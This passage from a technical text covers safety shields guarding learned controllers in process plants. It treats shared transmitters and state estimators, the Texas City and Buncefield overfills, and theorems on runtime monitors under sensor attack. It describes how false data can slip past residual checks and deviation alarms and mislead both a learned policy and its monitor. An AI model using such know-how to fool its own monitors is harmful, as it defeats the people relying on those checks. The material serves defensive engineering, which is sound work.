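IEC 61511 restricts this coupling in clause 11.2.10, which Kenexis quotes from the American edition of 2004. Designers may not use a safety function's device for ordinary control if its failure would upset the control and thereby cause a demand on that same function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Clause 8.2.1, which Emerson's *Sharing Devices between Control and Safety Instrumented Systems* also quotes, applies earlier in the design, when engineers set how reliable a safety function has to be. It requires them to account for common causes between the systems that create demands and the systems that respond to them.

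Clause 11.2.10 protects the safety system, so if an owner treats the shield as part of the control system, the policy and the shield can share all their transmitters without breaching it. The clause becomes relevant when the policy reads a transmitter that also triggers the safety system's trip.

Some sensor sharing between a controller and its safety system is easy to justify. Kenexis gives the example of flow transmitters that guard against backflow. In that plant, only a failed pump could reverse the flow, and the team that assessed the hazard found no flow controller failure that could do so. A frozen transmitter would therefore weaken the protection but would not cause backflow.

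Where one failure does both, engineers disagree about how far an analysis can justify the sharing. In the article that quotes the clause, Kenexis reports that some customers accept the risk, given good engineering and strict procedures. In another article, Kenexis says such sharing is often a clear violation that cannot be "assessed away" without a rigorous mathematical proof, which owners often cannot get.

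Boudreaux warns that the usual method, layer of protection analysis, often cannot deal with shared devices. The method multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by each layer's probability of failure. For the separator's single transmitter, that gives 0.04 × 0.02, or 0.0008 accidents a year. The real figure is 0.04, fifty times higher, because the two numbers being multiplied describe the same event. Boudreaux instead recommends a Markov model, which lists the states the equipment can be in (all working, one frozen, two frozen) and the rates at which failures and repairs move it between them. He concedes that the model can cost more than the instruments it saves, though an owner can often reuse the result. Len Laskowski, whom he consulted, would not consider sharing with fewer than three transmitters. Emerson's caution is somewhat more credible because it sells systems that make sharing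 a transmitter easy.

The clause also covers valves. The separator's shield works by closing the valve the policy has opened. If that valve sticks open, the policy can't control the level and the shield has no other way to correct it. Boudreaux describes the same weakness in plants where the safety system only cuts the air supply to the control valve. The usual solution is a separate shutdown valve, which the separator's safety system has but the shield does not.

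### Three transmitters for both purposes

Refineries often fit three transmitters for a safety-critical measurement. As Kenexis describes the practice, the safety system trips when two of the three readings pass the limit, which engineers call two-out-of-three voting. Less commonly, the owner also sends the three signals to the control system, which usually uses the middle value.

Suppose one of the separator's transmitters freezes at 70 cm while the others read 60 and 61. The controller uses the middle value, 61, so it is barely affected. If the level later falls for some other reason, the two working transmitters still supply the two votes needed for a trip, so a single frozen transmitter cannot both start the accident and block the protection.

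If a second transmitter freezes at 68 cm, the middle value is 68 cm, which is above target, so the controller opens the valve. The third transmitter registers the level falling below 30 cm, but the trip needs two low readings. Kenexis lists this as the first of three cases the arrangement leaves unprotected. The second is a common cause that disables all three transmitters. In the third, the system has already diagnosed two transmitters as faulty and relies on the remaining one until they are repaired, as in the first table. A strict time limit on repairs, such as 72 hours, makes this third case unlikely.

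If each transmitter is stuck with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are stuck is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012.

If 5 per cent of the failures affect all three transmitters at once (the beta factor again), this adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, for a total of about 0.0022. Nearly half the risk then comes from the common cause. With transmitters a tenth as likely to fail, the total would fall to about 0.00011, and the common cause would make up almost nine tenths of it.

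These figures are the probabilities that the shield misses a demand that arises elsewhere, and they apply to a shield with three transmitters of its own. When the controller and shield share transmitters, the second freeze also creates the demand, so the owner needs to know how often a second transmitter freezes before anyone has found the first. The next table gives the result for the rates used above, assuming that 5 per cent of freezes affect every level transmitter on the vessel.

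| Arrangement | Accidents a year, yearly tests | Accidents a year, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter, shared | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One transmitter each for policy and shield | 0.022 | 0.0037 |
| Three transmitters, all shared | 0.007 | 0.0024 |

On these invented figures, three shared transmitters do better than one each for the controller and the shield. Sharing takes one more instrument, and the advantage disappears if the common-cause share is large. Even so, "never share a sensor" is too simple a rule for faults. Kenexis says of its second case that extra transmitters to separate control from safety would not protect against something that disables all of them. That is right for transmitters of the same kind in the same place, but less convincing if the extra one works on another principle.

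### A policy that reads everything

The three-transmitter arrangement gives protection only if the controller receives the middle value and nothing else. Designers often give a learned controller raw measurements, hoping it will find useful patterns in them. If the separator's policy receives all three level readings separately, no rule makes it ignore one that disagrees with the other two.

Training may not teach the policy to use the middle of the three readings. On a simulator without sensor faults the readings agree, so a policy that relies on one of them performs as well as one that uses the middle value, and the training score doesn't show which method the policy has learned. Suppose it uses the average. If one transmitter freezes at 90 cm, the policy steers the average to its target of 60 cm, and the true level settles at 45 cm. With middle-value selection, the true level would have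 stayed at 60 cm and the frozen transmitter would only have needed maintenance.

A controller that reads more measurements can share more sensors with its shield. A conventional level controller needs the level, while the separator's policy also reads flow and pressure. Either measurement is a possible common cause of failure if the shield uses it too.

The shield's formula so far assumes that the inflow has stopped, which is safe but cautious. A designer could use the measured inflow instead and let the policy run closer to the limit. Suppose the inflow meter then sticks at 0.03 cubic metres a second when the true inflow is 0.01. The policy opens the valve fully to make room for the extra liquid. The shield uses the same false reading, so it waits until the level is about 31 cm, when it should have acted at 37 cm. By the time the valve has closed far enough, the level is down to about 24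 cm, well below the safety system's trip point, even though the level transmitter is working correctly. The cautious formula avoids this failure because it doesn't use the meter. A shield can do without some shared sensors by assuming the worst about what they measure.

All this makes the analysis under clause 11.2.10 harder. Kenexis could clear the backflow transmitters because the assessors could list the ways a flow controller fails. For a neural network with forty inputs, someone would have to show for each shared input that no wrong value can lead the policy to create a demand. It is usually easier to compute the middle value ahead of the policy and give the network only that. The network then loses any information in the differences between the transmitters, which is probably not much for controlling a level.

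### What separate transmitters still share

Giving the shield its own transmitter removes one shared part. The two instruments can still have a good deal in common.

| Shared by two transmitters | Event that can mislead both | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping point, the opening in the vessel wall | Wax or sand blocks it | A second opening, at some distance |
| Impulse line | Liquid in it freezes or leaks away | Separate lines with separately powered heating |
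| Calibration data | Someone enters the wrong liquid density | An independent source for the figure |
| Technician | One person repeats one mistake on both | Different people, or tests on different dates |
| Supplier | Both instruments contain the same design flaw | A second supplier |
| Measuring principle | Foam or a change of density | An instrument that works on another principle |

A change in liquid density can introduce such an error unnoticed. Suppose both transmitters infer the level from a pressure difference and are calibrated for a light oil of 750 kilograms per cubic metre. As the field ages, the vessel fills with water, which has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. Both transmitters then read a third too high, showing 30 cm when the true level is 22.5 cm. Each has its own tapping point, lines and working circuit, but because their readings agree, comparing them does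 not reveal the error.

Instruments deliberately chosen to be of different types would give different readings here, which is the reason for using them. A float's reading also changes with density, but by a different amount. Radar measures the distance to the surface and hardly depends on density, though foam can make its reading wrong.

### Texas City and Buncefield

Two accidents in 2005 show that a separate instrument does not always prevent an accident. Both were overfillings, the opposite hazard to gas blow-by, and both happened despite a separate high-level switch.

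On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower 52 metres tall. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what their instruments showed. The level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It read 97 per cent at around ten in the morning. By 13:04 it had fallen to 78 per cent, equivalent to about 2.4 metres, while the liquid actually stood at 48 metres. About a quarter of an hour later, the liquid had overflowed through the relief system and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

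BP's investigation, summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, found the transmitter fully submerged and giving a slowly falling signal. This type of transmitter senses the buoyancy of a submerged body. Once liquid covers the body completely, the signal depends on the liquid's density, not its level. The liquid in the tower was warming and becoming less dense, so the signal fell. The Safety Board also found that the calibration did not match the liquid at its working temperature. A check for frozen readings would not have caught the faulty transmitter, because its reading was changing, and in the direction the operator expected.

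A hardwired switch, unconnected to the transmitter, should have sounded an alarm at about 2.4 metres, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it. When no alarm sounded, the operator took this as confirmation that the level had fallen. A sight glass on the tower was too dirty to read, which also prevented technicians from calibrating the transmitter properly.

Texas City had separate sensors, but the same poor maintenance made them all ineffective. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no written test procedures for the unit's instruments and no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. The tower had no automatic shutdown on high level. Because the control valves were in manual mode, the faulty reading misled a person rather than a controller, but a policy trained to rely on that transmitter would have had no better information.

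Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, had an automatic shutdown. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the underlying causes, the gauge on a petrol tank stopped tracking the level at 03:05 on 11 December while the tank kept filling. The tank had three alarms at rising levels, but all three took their reading from that gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch above them should have closed the incoming pipelines, but it also failed. Petrol spilled from 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded soon after six o'clock, injuring over 40 people.

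The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a periodic test, the lever therefore stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it. The test thus disabled the switch, even though regular testing is the standard remedy for protection that has failed unnoticed.

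IChemE's summary of the accident identifies the gauge as servo and the switch as digital, so Buncefield had two kinds of device. The three alarms all depended on the gauge. The switch had its own sensor and shutdown action, but it was ineffective because nobody who fitted or operated it understood how it worked.

Buncefield falls mostly under the *f* × *p* term of the accident rate, *f* × *p* + *c*. The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and each time the switch might have been needed. The switch had already failed when the last demand came. The two faults had different mechanisms, but lax maintenance raised both *f* and *p*, and an analysis limited to shared hardware would miss that.

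The official investigation board required overfill protection to stop the supply "by means that are fully independent of the tank gauging system", including the level sensor, the logic and the means of stopping the flow (Process Engineering, *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*). It also told operators to review how they test such systems, which would probably have made more difference at Buncefield than independence. The board considered servo gauges vulnerable to several kinds of failure and saw safety benefits in newer sensing technology (Process Engineering, *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems*, 2007).

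### Assured and unassured inputs

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269-21, describes a shield for drones whose control software cannot be certified in the usual way. It calls data or equipment "assured" if sufficient evidence shows that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. Everything else is unassured, and the shield may not use or trust it directly.

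Unassured data can still enter the shield through an assured function that the standard calls an Input Manager. It validates both assured and unassured data, checks them for consistency and passes assured data to the rest of the shield. One check the standard defines is dynamic consistency, which compares independently measured variables using a known model of how they behave together.

In the separator, the Input Manager would compare the change in level with the difference between inflow and outflow. In the opening example, the valve is fully open and the inflow is 0.02 cubic metres a second, so the level should fall by 5 cm in ten seconds, but the reading doesn't change. The Input Manager can reject the reading after ten or twenty seconds, which leaves the shield ample time to close the valve. The shield must then keep the valve closed until someone restores a level reading or shuts the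 plant down, because the conventional controller cannot work without a level reading.

The policy's own output is also unassured data. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of the draft by members of the group revising it, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues report a debate over whether that output should also pass through the Input Manager, which would check the command without altering it. In most programming languages, any comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, so a shield that checks whether the predicted level is below the limit would get a false result and pass the command. Nagarajan and colleagues insist that the monitor be protected from corruption by unassured data, however the designer arranges it.

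ASTM's definition of "assured" only partly addresses shared sensors, because it concerns the evidence behind an instrument and not which components read it. A certified level transmitter that feeds both the policy and the shield meets the definition but can still freeze. Independence comes from the dynamic consistency check, and only if the variables it compares are measured independently. If a single failed power supply freezes both the level and inflow readings at their last values, the readings may stay consistent with each other for quite a while.

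### Remedies against a fault and against a compromise

How useful each remedy is depends on whether an adversary is keeping the false reading plausible. The Stuxnet attackers, for example, replayed recorded sensor values to hide what the machines were doing.

| Remedy | Against a fault | Against a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated transmitter for the shield | One frozen instrument no longer misleads both | Works if its signal travels by a path the adversary cannot reach |
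| Different measuring principle | Good against density errors, foam and design flaws | Little use if the adversary alters the signals after the instruments |
| Deviation alarm | Finds a single frozen instrument early | Fails if the false reading stays within the alarm band |
| Voting or middle value | Tolerates one wrong reading of three | Tolerates one compromised reading, but not access to two |

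The deviation alarm is the most cost-effective protection against faults. With three shared transmitters and yearly tests, about 0.005 accidents a year came from a second transmitter freezing before anyone had discovered that the first was frozen. If an alarm reveals the first freeze promptly and technicians repair it within 72 hours, that figure drops to less than 0.0001. The alarm does not prevent the 0.002 accidents a year from common causes, because three transmitters that freeze together at 60 cm all give the same reading and do not trigger it.

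The alarm limits how far an adversary can falsify a reading without being detected. If the alarm sounds at a difference of 5 cm, the adversary can keep a reading 4.9 cm too high indefinitely. The shield should therefore add the full alarm threshold to its margin. Otherwise it may act at a true level of 37 cm when it needs to act at 42 cm, and the level can then fall to 25 cm.

Middle-value selection limits how far one compromised transmitter can shift the reading. If the two uncompromised transmitters read 44 and 46 cm, the middle value lies between 44 and 46 whatever the third one shows, whereas an average could fall outside that range. This guarantee assumes that an adversary controls only one of the three transmitters. An adversary can compromise all three through a single point of access if they connect to the same input card or if one computer can change their settings. Recovering the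 plant's state from partly corrupted measurements is a larger problem, which the state estimator handles.

A simple float switch wired directly to the shield or the safety system is hard to compromise because it contains no software, so an adversary would have to tamper with the switch or its wiring on site. It can also jam without anyone noticing, as the one at Texas City did, because it gives no reading to compare until the level reaches it. An owner who chooses it for security has to test it by moving the liquid or the float, and check afterwards that it works again.

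## Shared state estimators

The separator's shield needs only a level and a valve position, and instruments measure both. Most plants lack instruments for some of the quantities a shield needs. A grid operator cannot put a meter on every line, and a robot cannot directly measure its exact distance from a wall it passed a minute ago. Engineers use a state estimator to estimate the missing values.

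A typical estimator repeatedly predicts the new state from the previous one and the commands sent since, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Suppose waves on the liquid make the separator's level reading fluctuate by 3 cm. An estimator that predicts the level from the valve position and the inflow, and corrects by 10 per cent of the residual each second, gives a much steadier estimate. If the vessel has no inflow meter, a similar calculation can estimate the inflow from how fast the level changes at a given valve opening.

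The controller and the shield often use the same estimate because the plant has only one, and a second would need its own model, tuning and maintenance. Two estimates would also sometimes disagree, so the shield would block some commands for no reason an operator could see. Researchers tend to build the sharing into their designs. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) and *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) both feed one estimate to the controller and to the filter that checks it. Both allow for errors in that estimate, whereas most modified barrier functions assume that the shield has the true state, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025).

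### How one estimate misleads both

The estimate that both the policy and the shield act on can be wrong even if every instrument is accurate. In the earlier example, the outlet valve passes a quarter more liquid than the model assumes. With the valve fully open, the estimator underpredicts how fast the level falls, and its estimate settles about 2.3 cm above the true level. If the designer lowers the correction to 2 per cent of the residual to suppress more noise, the error exceeds 5 cm after half a minute and is still growing.

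A wrong topology is an error in the model about which components are connected. Suppose a technician leaves open a small hand valve that bypasses the separator's outlet valve, and the model omits the bypass. The estimate is again too high, but the recoverable set is also wrong. If the inflow has stopped, the level will keep falling through the bypass even after the shield closes the outlet valve at 42 cm. In a power grid, the topology records which breakers are closed and therefore which lines carry current. One missing line status helped disable a grid operator's estimator before the 2003 blackout in North America.

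A corrupted measurement can produce an estimate that looks more plausible than the measurement. In the earlier example, the level reading froze at 70 cm with the valve fully open and liquid still coming in. The model predicts a fall of half a centimetre a second, but the correction pulls the estimate back toward 70 cm, so the estimate settles at 65.5 cm while the vessel empties. The residual stays at 5 cm, which triggers an alarm only if the threshold is set below that.

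Grid operators do set such alarms, and reject measurements with large residuals. Liu, Ning and Reiter started a large literature by showing that false data can pass this test. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) gives the general form of the attack, in which coordinated false measurements can shift the estimate without changing the residual. This is possible because the test only measures how well the readings fit each other and the model, and false readings can fit perfectly. The attacker usually has to control several meters at once, although the layout of some grids reduces the number. The attacker also needs to know how the grid is configured, as Mohammad (2018) notes in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*.

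Later work studied how a false estimate affects the functions that depend on it. The bibliography of *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists studies of undetectable attacks on the topology and of false data in automatic generation control and remedial action schemes, the automatic responses that protect a grid in an emergency. Generation control corresponds to the separator's controller, and the remedial action scheme corresponds to its shield.

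### Counting corrupted sensors

If one of three level transmitters is corrupted, the two that agree give the correct level (this is the voting described under shared sensors). If there are only two transmitters and they read 60 and 30 cm, no algorithm can determine which is correct, however fast the computer, because either reading could be the false one. Four transmitters with two corrupted can produce the same tie. In general, tolerating *q* corrupted transmitters requires 2*q* + 1 transmitters in total.

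Most plants measure several different quantities, so the number of instruments alone does not determine how many corrupted channels an estimator can tolerate. A state is observable if the readings over some period, together with the known commands, fit only one state. An estimator can recover the true state despite *q* corrupted channels only if the state remains observable after *any* 2*q* channels are removed, a property called 2*q*-sparse observability.

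Suppose two candidate states both fit the data, each on the assumption that at most *q* channels are wrong. Together, these assumptions exclude at most 2*q* channels, and the remaining channels fit both states. If the remaining channels always determine the state, the two candidates must be the same. Otherwise, some set of readings will fit two different states equally well.

Two level transmitters and an inflow meter on a separator are not always enough to identify one corrupted instrument by majority. Without the transmitters, only the inflow meter is left, and it shows how the level changes but not the starting level. If one transmitter freezes, comparing it with the meter will reveal the fault, as in the consistency check described earlier. If one reads a constant 10 cm too high, both transmitters show the same changes in level, so the meter's readings are equally consistent with both.

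Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, worked out what remains when the condition fails.

| The state stays observable after removing any | What the readings reveal with *q* channels corrupted |
|---|---|
| 2*q* channels | The true state |
| *q* channels, but not 2*q* | That something is wrong, and a finite list of possible states |
| Fewer than *q* channels | Possibly nothing, since the attack can stay hidden |

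The separator with two transmitters and a meter belongs in the middle row.

This theory predates its use for shields. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) characterised how many attacks a linear system can withstand and used methods from error-correcting codes to recover the state. They also showed that designing a resilient controller reduces to designing a resilient estimator. A better controller therefore will not make up for a lack of sensors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) derives a different condition for an adversary who also attacks the commands on their way to the plant.

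### A theorem for shields under measurement attack

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies sparse observability to a shield's decision. The plant is a mobile network divided into cells, each with a base station. A learned policy shifts load between the cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback before a cell overloads. Much of the monitor's information comes from handsets, which an adversary can buy in a shop.

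The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The network follows a known linear model, and the measurements contain no noise.
- An adversary controls up to *q* measurement channels, always the same ones, and can make them show anything. The adversary also influences the learned controller.
- The monitor reacts without delay, but it may hand over only once the state has left a trigger set, the region in which the learned controller is supposed to run undisturbed.
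- The learned controller is able to push the network into the states that the false readings can hide.

Under these assumptions, the monitor keeps the network safe against every such attack if and only if the network is 2*q*-sparse observable.

If the condition holds, the monitor can compute the true state from the corrupted readings, and the usual argument for a shield applies. If the condition fails, two histories of the network can produce identical readings even though one is well inside the trigger set and the other is heading for overload. The monitor is not allowed to interrupt the harmless one, so it can't interrupt the dangerous one either, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the adversary's strategy.

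The rule against early interruption is essential because a monitor that hands over control at the slightest uncertainty is always safe but hardly ever lets the learned controller run. The theorem therefore determines when an owner can use the learned controller safely.

The assumption about reachable states also matters, but only for the second half of the proof. Al-Eryani found that, on a ring of six cells, a policy could reach the hidden states with three or more actuators but not with one or two. Similarly, a separator would be protected regardless of its transmitter readings if its outlet valve were too small to drain the vessel faster than it fills.

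### When only the safety-relevant quantity matters

A shield only has to determine which side of a limit the plant is on, so the condition can be weaker. After any 2*q* channels are removed, the remaining channels must still determine the safety-relevant quantity, even if they don't determine the whole state.

Suppose the separator has three level transmitters and drains into a tank with one gauge. The tank's level can't be determined without that gauge, so an estimator that has to recover both levels tolerates no corrupted channels. A shield that guards only against gas blow-by tolerates one, because it needs only the separator's level, which the three transmitters can determine even if one is corrupted.

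Tan and colleagues had published a similar condition two years earlier, but Al-Eryani does not cite it. In their example, a vehicle has two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and two for each of its two velocities. If one sensor is corrupted, the position can become ambiguous, but the velocity cannot, because it can also be inferred from changes in position. A designer can therefore guarantee in advance that the vehicle will obey a speed limit, but not that it will stay within a fence.

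Al-Eryani computed how many corrupted channels the monitor tolerates under different definitions of "unsafe". The calculation was for the six-cell ring, with one handset-based channel per cell and two counters inside base stations.

| What counts as unsafe | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Overload in any of the six cells | 1 |
| Overload in one particular cell | 2 |
| Overload in either of two opposite cells | 2 |
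| Overload in any of three particular cells | 1 |
| Too much load in total | 3 |

The narrower definition that produces this gain also guarantees less. A network can stay within its limit on total load while one cell is badly overloaded. An owner should choose the definition based on what would cause harm, then check how many corrupted channels it allows. The gain depends on the network's layout. Across 32 simulated networks, using the limit on total load raised the number of corrupted channels allowed in 78 per cent of cases, but never in networks arranged as a one-way chain.

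Channels the adversary cannot reach help more. With three base-station counters instead of two, the ring had nine channels. The monitor tolerated two corrupted channels if any of the nine could be corrupted, but it tolerated six if the adversary could reach only the six handset channels, because the three counters were enough to determine the state of the whole ring. Load that leaves one cell moves to its neighbours, so counters in three cells reveal the load in the others over a few steps. With only two counters, knowing which channels the adversary could reach did not increase the number of corrupted channels tolerated, and a fourth or fifth counter did not increase it beyond six. Without any assumption about which channels were corrupted, the monitor tolerated two corrupted channels when two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring.

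This suggests checking whether the measurements an adversary could not reach are enough to determine the plant's safety-relevant quantity. If they are, the shield can ignore the rest.

### Five monitors and one attack

If too few trustworthy channels are available, the outcome depends on the monitor's rule for ambiguous readings. Al-Eryani tested five monitors against the same simulated attack, with the safety limit set at 1.

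| How the monitor treats the possible states | Highest value reached | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one, which the adversary can influence | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits one compromise state to all readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Hands over as soon as the possible states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Hands over when any possible state is near the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but with an estimate several steps old | 18.5 | Step 18, after the limit at step 16 |

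The compromise fit, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, withstood this attack but is not guaranteed to withstand others. Without noise, the monitor that considers every possible state is guaranteed to hand over control if the true state approaches the limit, because the true state is always among the possible ones and the worst of them is at least as bad. This monitor also let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that reacted to any disagreement.

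The weakness of this monitor is that it also responds to false states. If the separator's two transmitters read 60 and 32 cm, a shield of this kind must act on the 32 cm reading even if an adversary produced it. An adversary with enough control over the readings and the policy can force the fallback at any time, and no monitor that reads only those channels can prevent this. If the fallback is harmless, the attack reduces availability but not safety. It is doubtful that the separator has a harmless fallback, because the conventional controller also needs a level reading and a shut valve eventually overfills the vessel.

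Al-Eryani also tested an adversary who sends real extra traffic into a cell rather than forging data. The monitor therefore had accurate data and responded correctly. The fallback could handle 2 additional sessions per period but not 5, so even a shield with perfect information needs a fallback strong enough for the disturbance.

### How far to trust the theorem

The work is a single-author preprint about a linear model of a mobile network, and most of its numbers come from one ring of six cells. The integers in the tables will not carry over to other plants, but the argument about indistinguishable histories should, since it uses little that is specific to radio.

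The equivalence holds only without noise. With noise of limited size, a monitor that considers every possible state still never misses a dangerous one, but the learned controller may no longer get to run. Al-Eryani shows that it can run undisturbed up to a value τ₀, with a handover at τ, exactly when

margin ≥ 2*v* / (τ − τ₀).

Here *v* is the largest noise over the observation period. The margin measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity still shows up in the readings after the worst 2*q* channels are removed. In the example, the margin is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the monitor can tolerate noise up to about 0.046.

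An owner has to calculate all this from a model, and small errors in the model can distort the answer. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples of the simulated network's output. The model was accurate to about 0.14 per cent, yet it raised the calculated number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate from one to three. In the true network, symmetry makes some states impossible to observe. The fitted model is slightly asymmetric, so those states become observable in theory, but their effect is far too faint to measure. The error disappeared when the calculation ignored margins below a stated minimum. Anyone who claims that a plant tolerates three corrupted sensors should therefore state the minimum margin used in the calculation.

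Model errors also make an attack easier to detect, because the adversary has to know the network to stay hidden. When the adversary's model had a 1 per cent error, the monitor detected the attack in 92 per cent of random trials. With a 0.5 per cent error, it detected the attack in 76 per cent. An owner cannot count on such errors, because the adversary may have obtained the same model the engineers use.

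Finally, the theorem excludes an adversary who alters the plant or works inside its infrastructure, a case that belongs with shared networks. In a mobile network, such an adversary would have compromised a base station, and in the separator, they would have access to the equipment that carries the trusted readings.

### Filters built for wrong estimates

Shield designers have approached wrong estimates differently, by assuming that the error has a known maximum. One method checks the safety condition at the estimated state and adds a margin, as the separator's shield did for a level error of up to 3 cm. Another looks for a command that is safe in every state within that maximum error of the estimate.

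Rober, Jia and How compared both filters in simulated flights of a quadrotor drone around an obstacle. They ran each filter 1,000 times, with a random error in the estimate that stayed constant during each run. The results below are for the larger of the two error sizes they reported. "Unsafe" includes collisions and other broken limits, and "timeout" means the drone stayed safe but did not arrive in time.

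| Filter | Unsafe | Timeout | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Margin that adapts during the run | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Command safe in every possible state | 0% | 2% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

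The fixed margins come from Nanayakkara and colleagues. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) presented the adaptive margin in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* and tested it outdoors on a tracked robot whose position estimate drifts between satellite fixes. The adaptive margin did better at the smaller error, where it had no unsafe runs.

*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) presents the filter that covers every possible state. In the paper's own simulations, the filter was less cautious than the alternatives. Rober and colleagues found it hesitant around an obstacle, because some of the possible states call for passing on the left and others on the right. A low-level limit in a vessel doesn't cause this problem, because closing the outlet valve is the right response in every possible state.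 The problem returns if the vessel must also not overfill and the estimation error is so large that the vessel could be in danger of either running low or overfilling.

Rober and colleagues propose the last two filters in the table. The first uses the worst case for how the plant would move by itself, but calculates the effect of the command only at the estimated state. The second replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is trained first to imitate that calculation and then, in simulated runs, to be less cautious. This second filter has no formal guarantee and puts a learned component inside the shield. It had no failures in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

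The researchers also tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot stayed safe in seven of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in all ten with the learned margin. If the two filters were equally good, chance alone would put all three collisions in the ordinary filter's trials about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had also set the filter's error limit to cover both the drift and the error they added.

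*GUARDIAN* is meant for plants where a neural network estimates the state, for example from camera images, and an adversary can alter the images slightly. While the plant is running, a verification program computes how far any alteration up to a given strength could move the network's output, and the filter picks the command that is best in the worst of the resulting states. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing with a camera, the attack drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and so did 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the camera images. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds a step. The proof covers plants with a single control input and a known maximum strength of attack. When Rober, Jia and How later applied the method to steering around an obstacle, where the proof's conditions do not hold, it allowed collisions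 and often failed to reach the goal.

All these filters need someone to supply a maximum error. No useful maximum exists for the frozen transmitter. A margin that covered its 28 cm error would require a reading of 70 cm, which is above the target level, so the policy would never run.

Filters designed for sensor attacks assume a limit on the number of corrupted channels instead of a maximum error. The filter in Tan and colleagues (2024) lists every state that the readings allow and searches for a command that is safe in all of them. In an example using a vehicle with eight sensors, three were corrupted and four states remained possible. The filter kept both the true path and the false one it was tracking within the limits. Finding the four states required checking all 56 ways of leaving out three sensors, and this number grows quickly in larger plants. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data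 Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear plants.

There may be no single command that is safe in every possible state, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) describe a version for drones that allows for noise and does not assume in advance that any particular sensor can be trusted. If no command is safe in every possible state, the filter makes the drone stop in the air. They report that it kept the drone safe in simulations and in flight. A drone can usually stop safely, but a vessel with liquid still flowing in has no equivalent action.

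### Same data, separate data or no estimator

Adding a second estimator that reads the same measurements protects against programming errors and bad tuning in either one. It can also expose a wrong model. In the example of the oversized valve, a second estimator that corrects by half the residual each second would be only about 0.3 cm too high, against 2.3 cm for the first, and an engineer who saw the gap would have reason to check the model. A second estimator does little against false data. With the reading frozen at 70 cm, the first estimator settles at 65.5 cm and the second at 69.5 cm. The disagreement justifies an alarm, but both estimates are far above the true level, and an adversary can choose readings on which the estimators agree. The theorem rules out any improvement of this kind against an adversary, because a second estimator is another function of the same channels.

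An estimator with its own instruments is a much better remedy. The owner can check its independence by crossing out every shield measurement that the policy also reads. If the remaining measurements still determine the safety-relevant quantity, false data in the policy's channels cannot mislead the shield. In the separator, a separate level transmitter passes this test, but a separate inflow meter fails because inflow alone does not determine the level.

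Two dependencies can remain even when the shield has its own estimator. First, engineers may take the valve's capacity for both models from the same data sheet, so an error in the sheet biases both estimates in the same direction. Timing how fast the vessel drains would give the shield's model an independent value for the capacity. Second, someone may later merge the two estimates into one that both the policy and the shield use. Merging reduces the error from ordinary noise, but it brings back the shared estimator. The shield may still compare its estimate with the policy's and raise an alarm if the two disagree, or use whichever is closer to danger, as long as the policy's data can never make the shield less cautious.

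The shield can also act on a direct measurement, such as one from a switch at a fixed level, instead of an estimate. Neither a wrong model nor a corrupted estimate can then affect when it acts, except that the level itself is chosen using a model. This makes the shield more cautious. Because the switch has no information about the valve, its level must be set for a fully open valve. It therefore acts at 42 cm, whereas the shield's formula would allow 33.5 cm with the valve half open. With a target of 60 cm, this reduces the policy's room from 26.5 to 18 cm, which should hardly affect a well-behaved policy.

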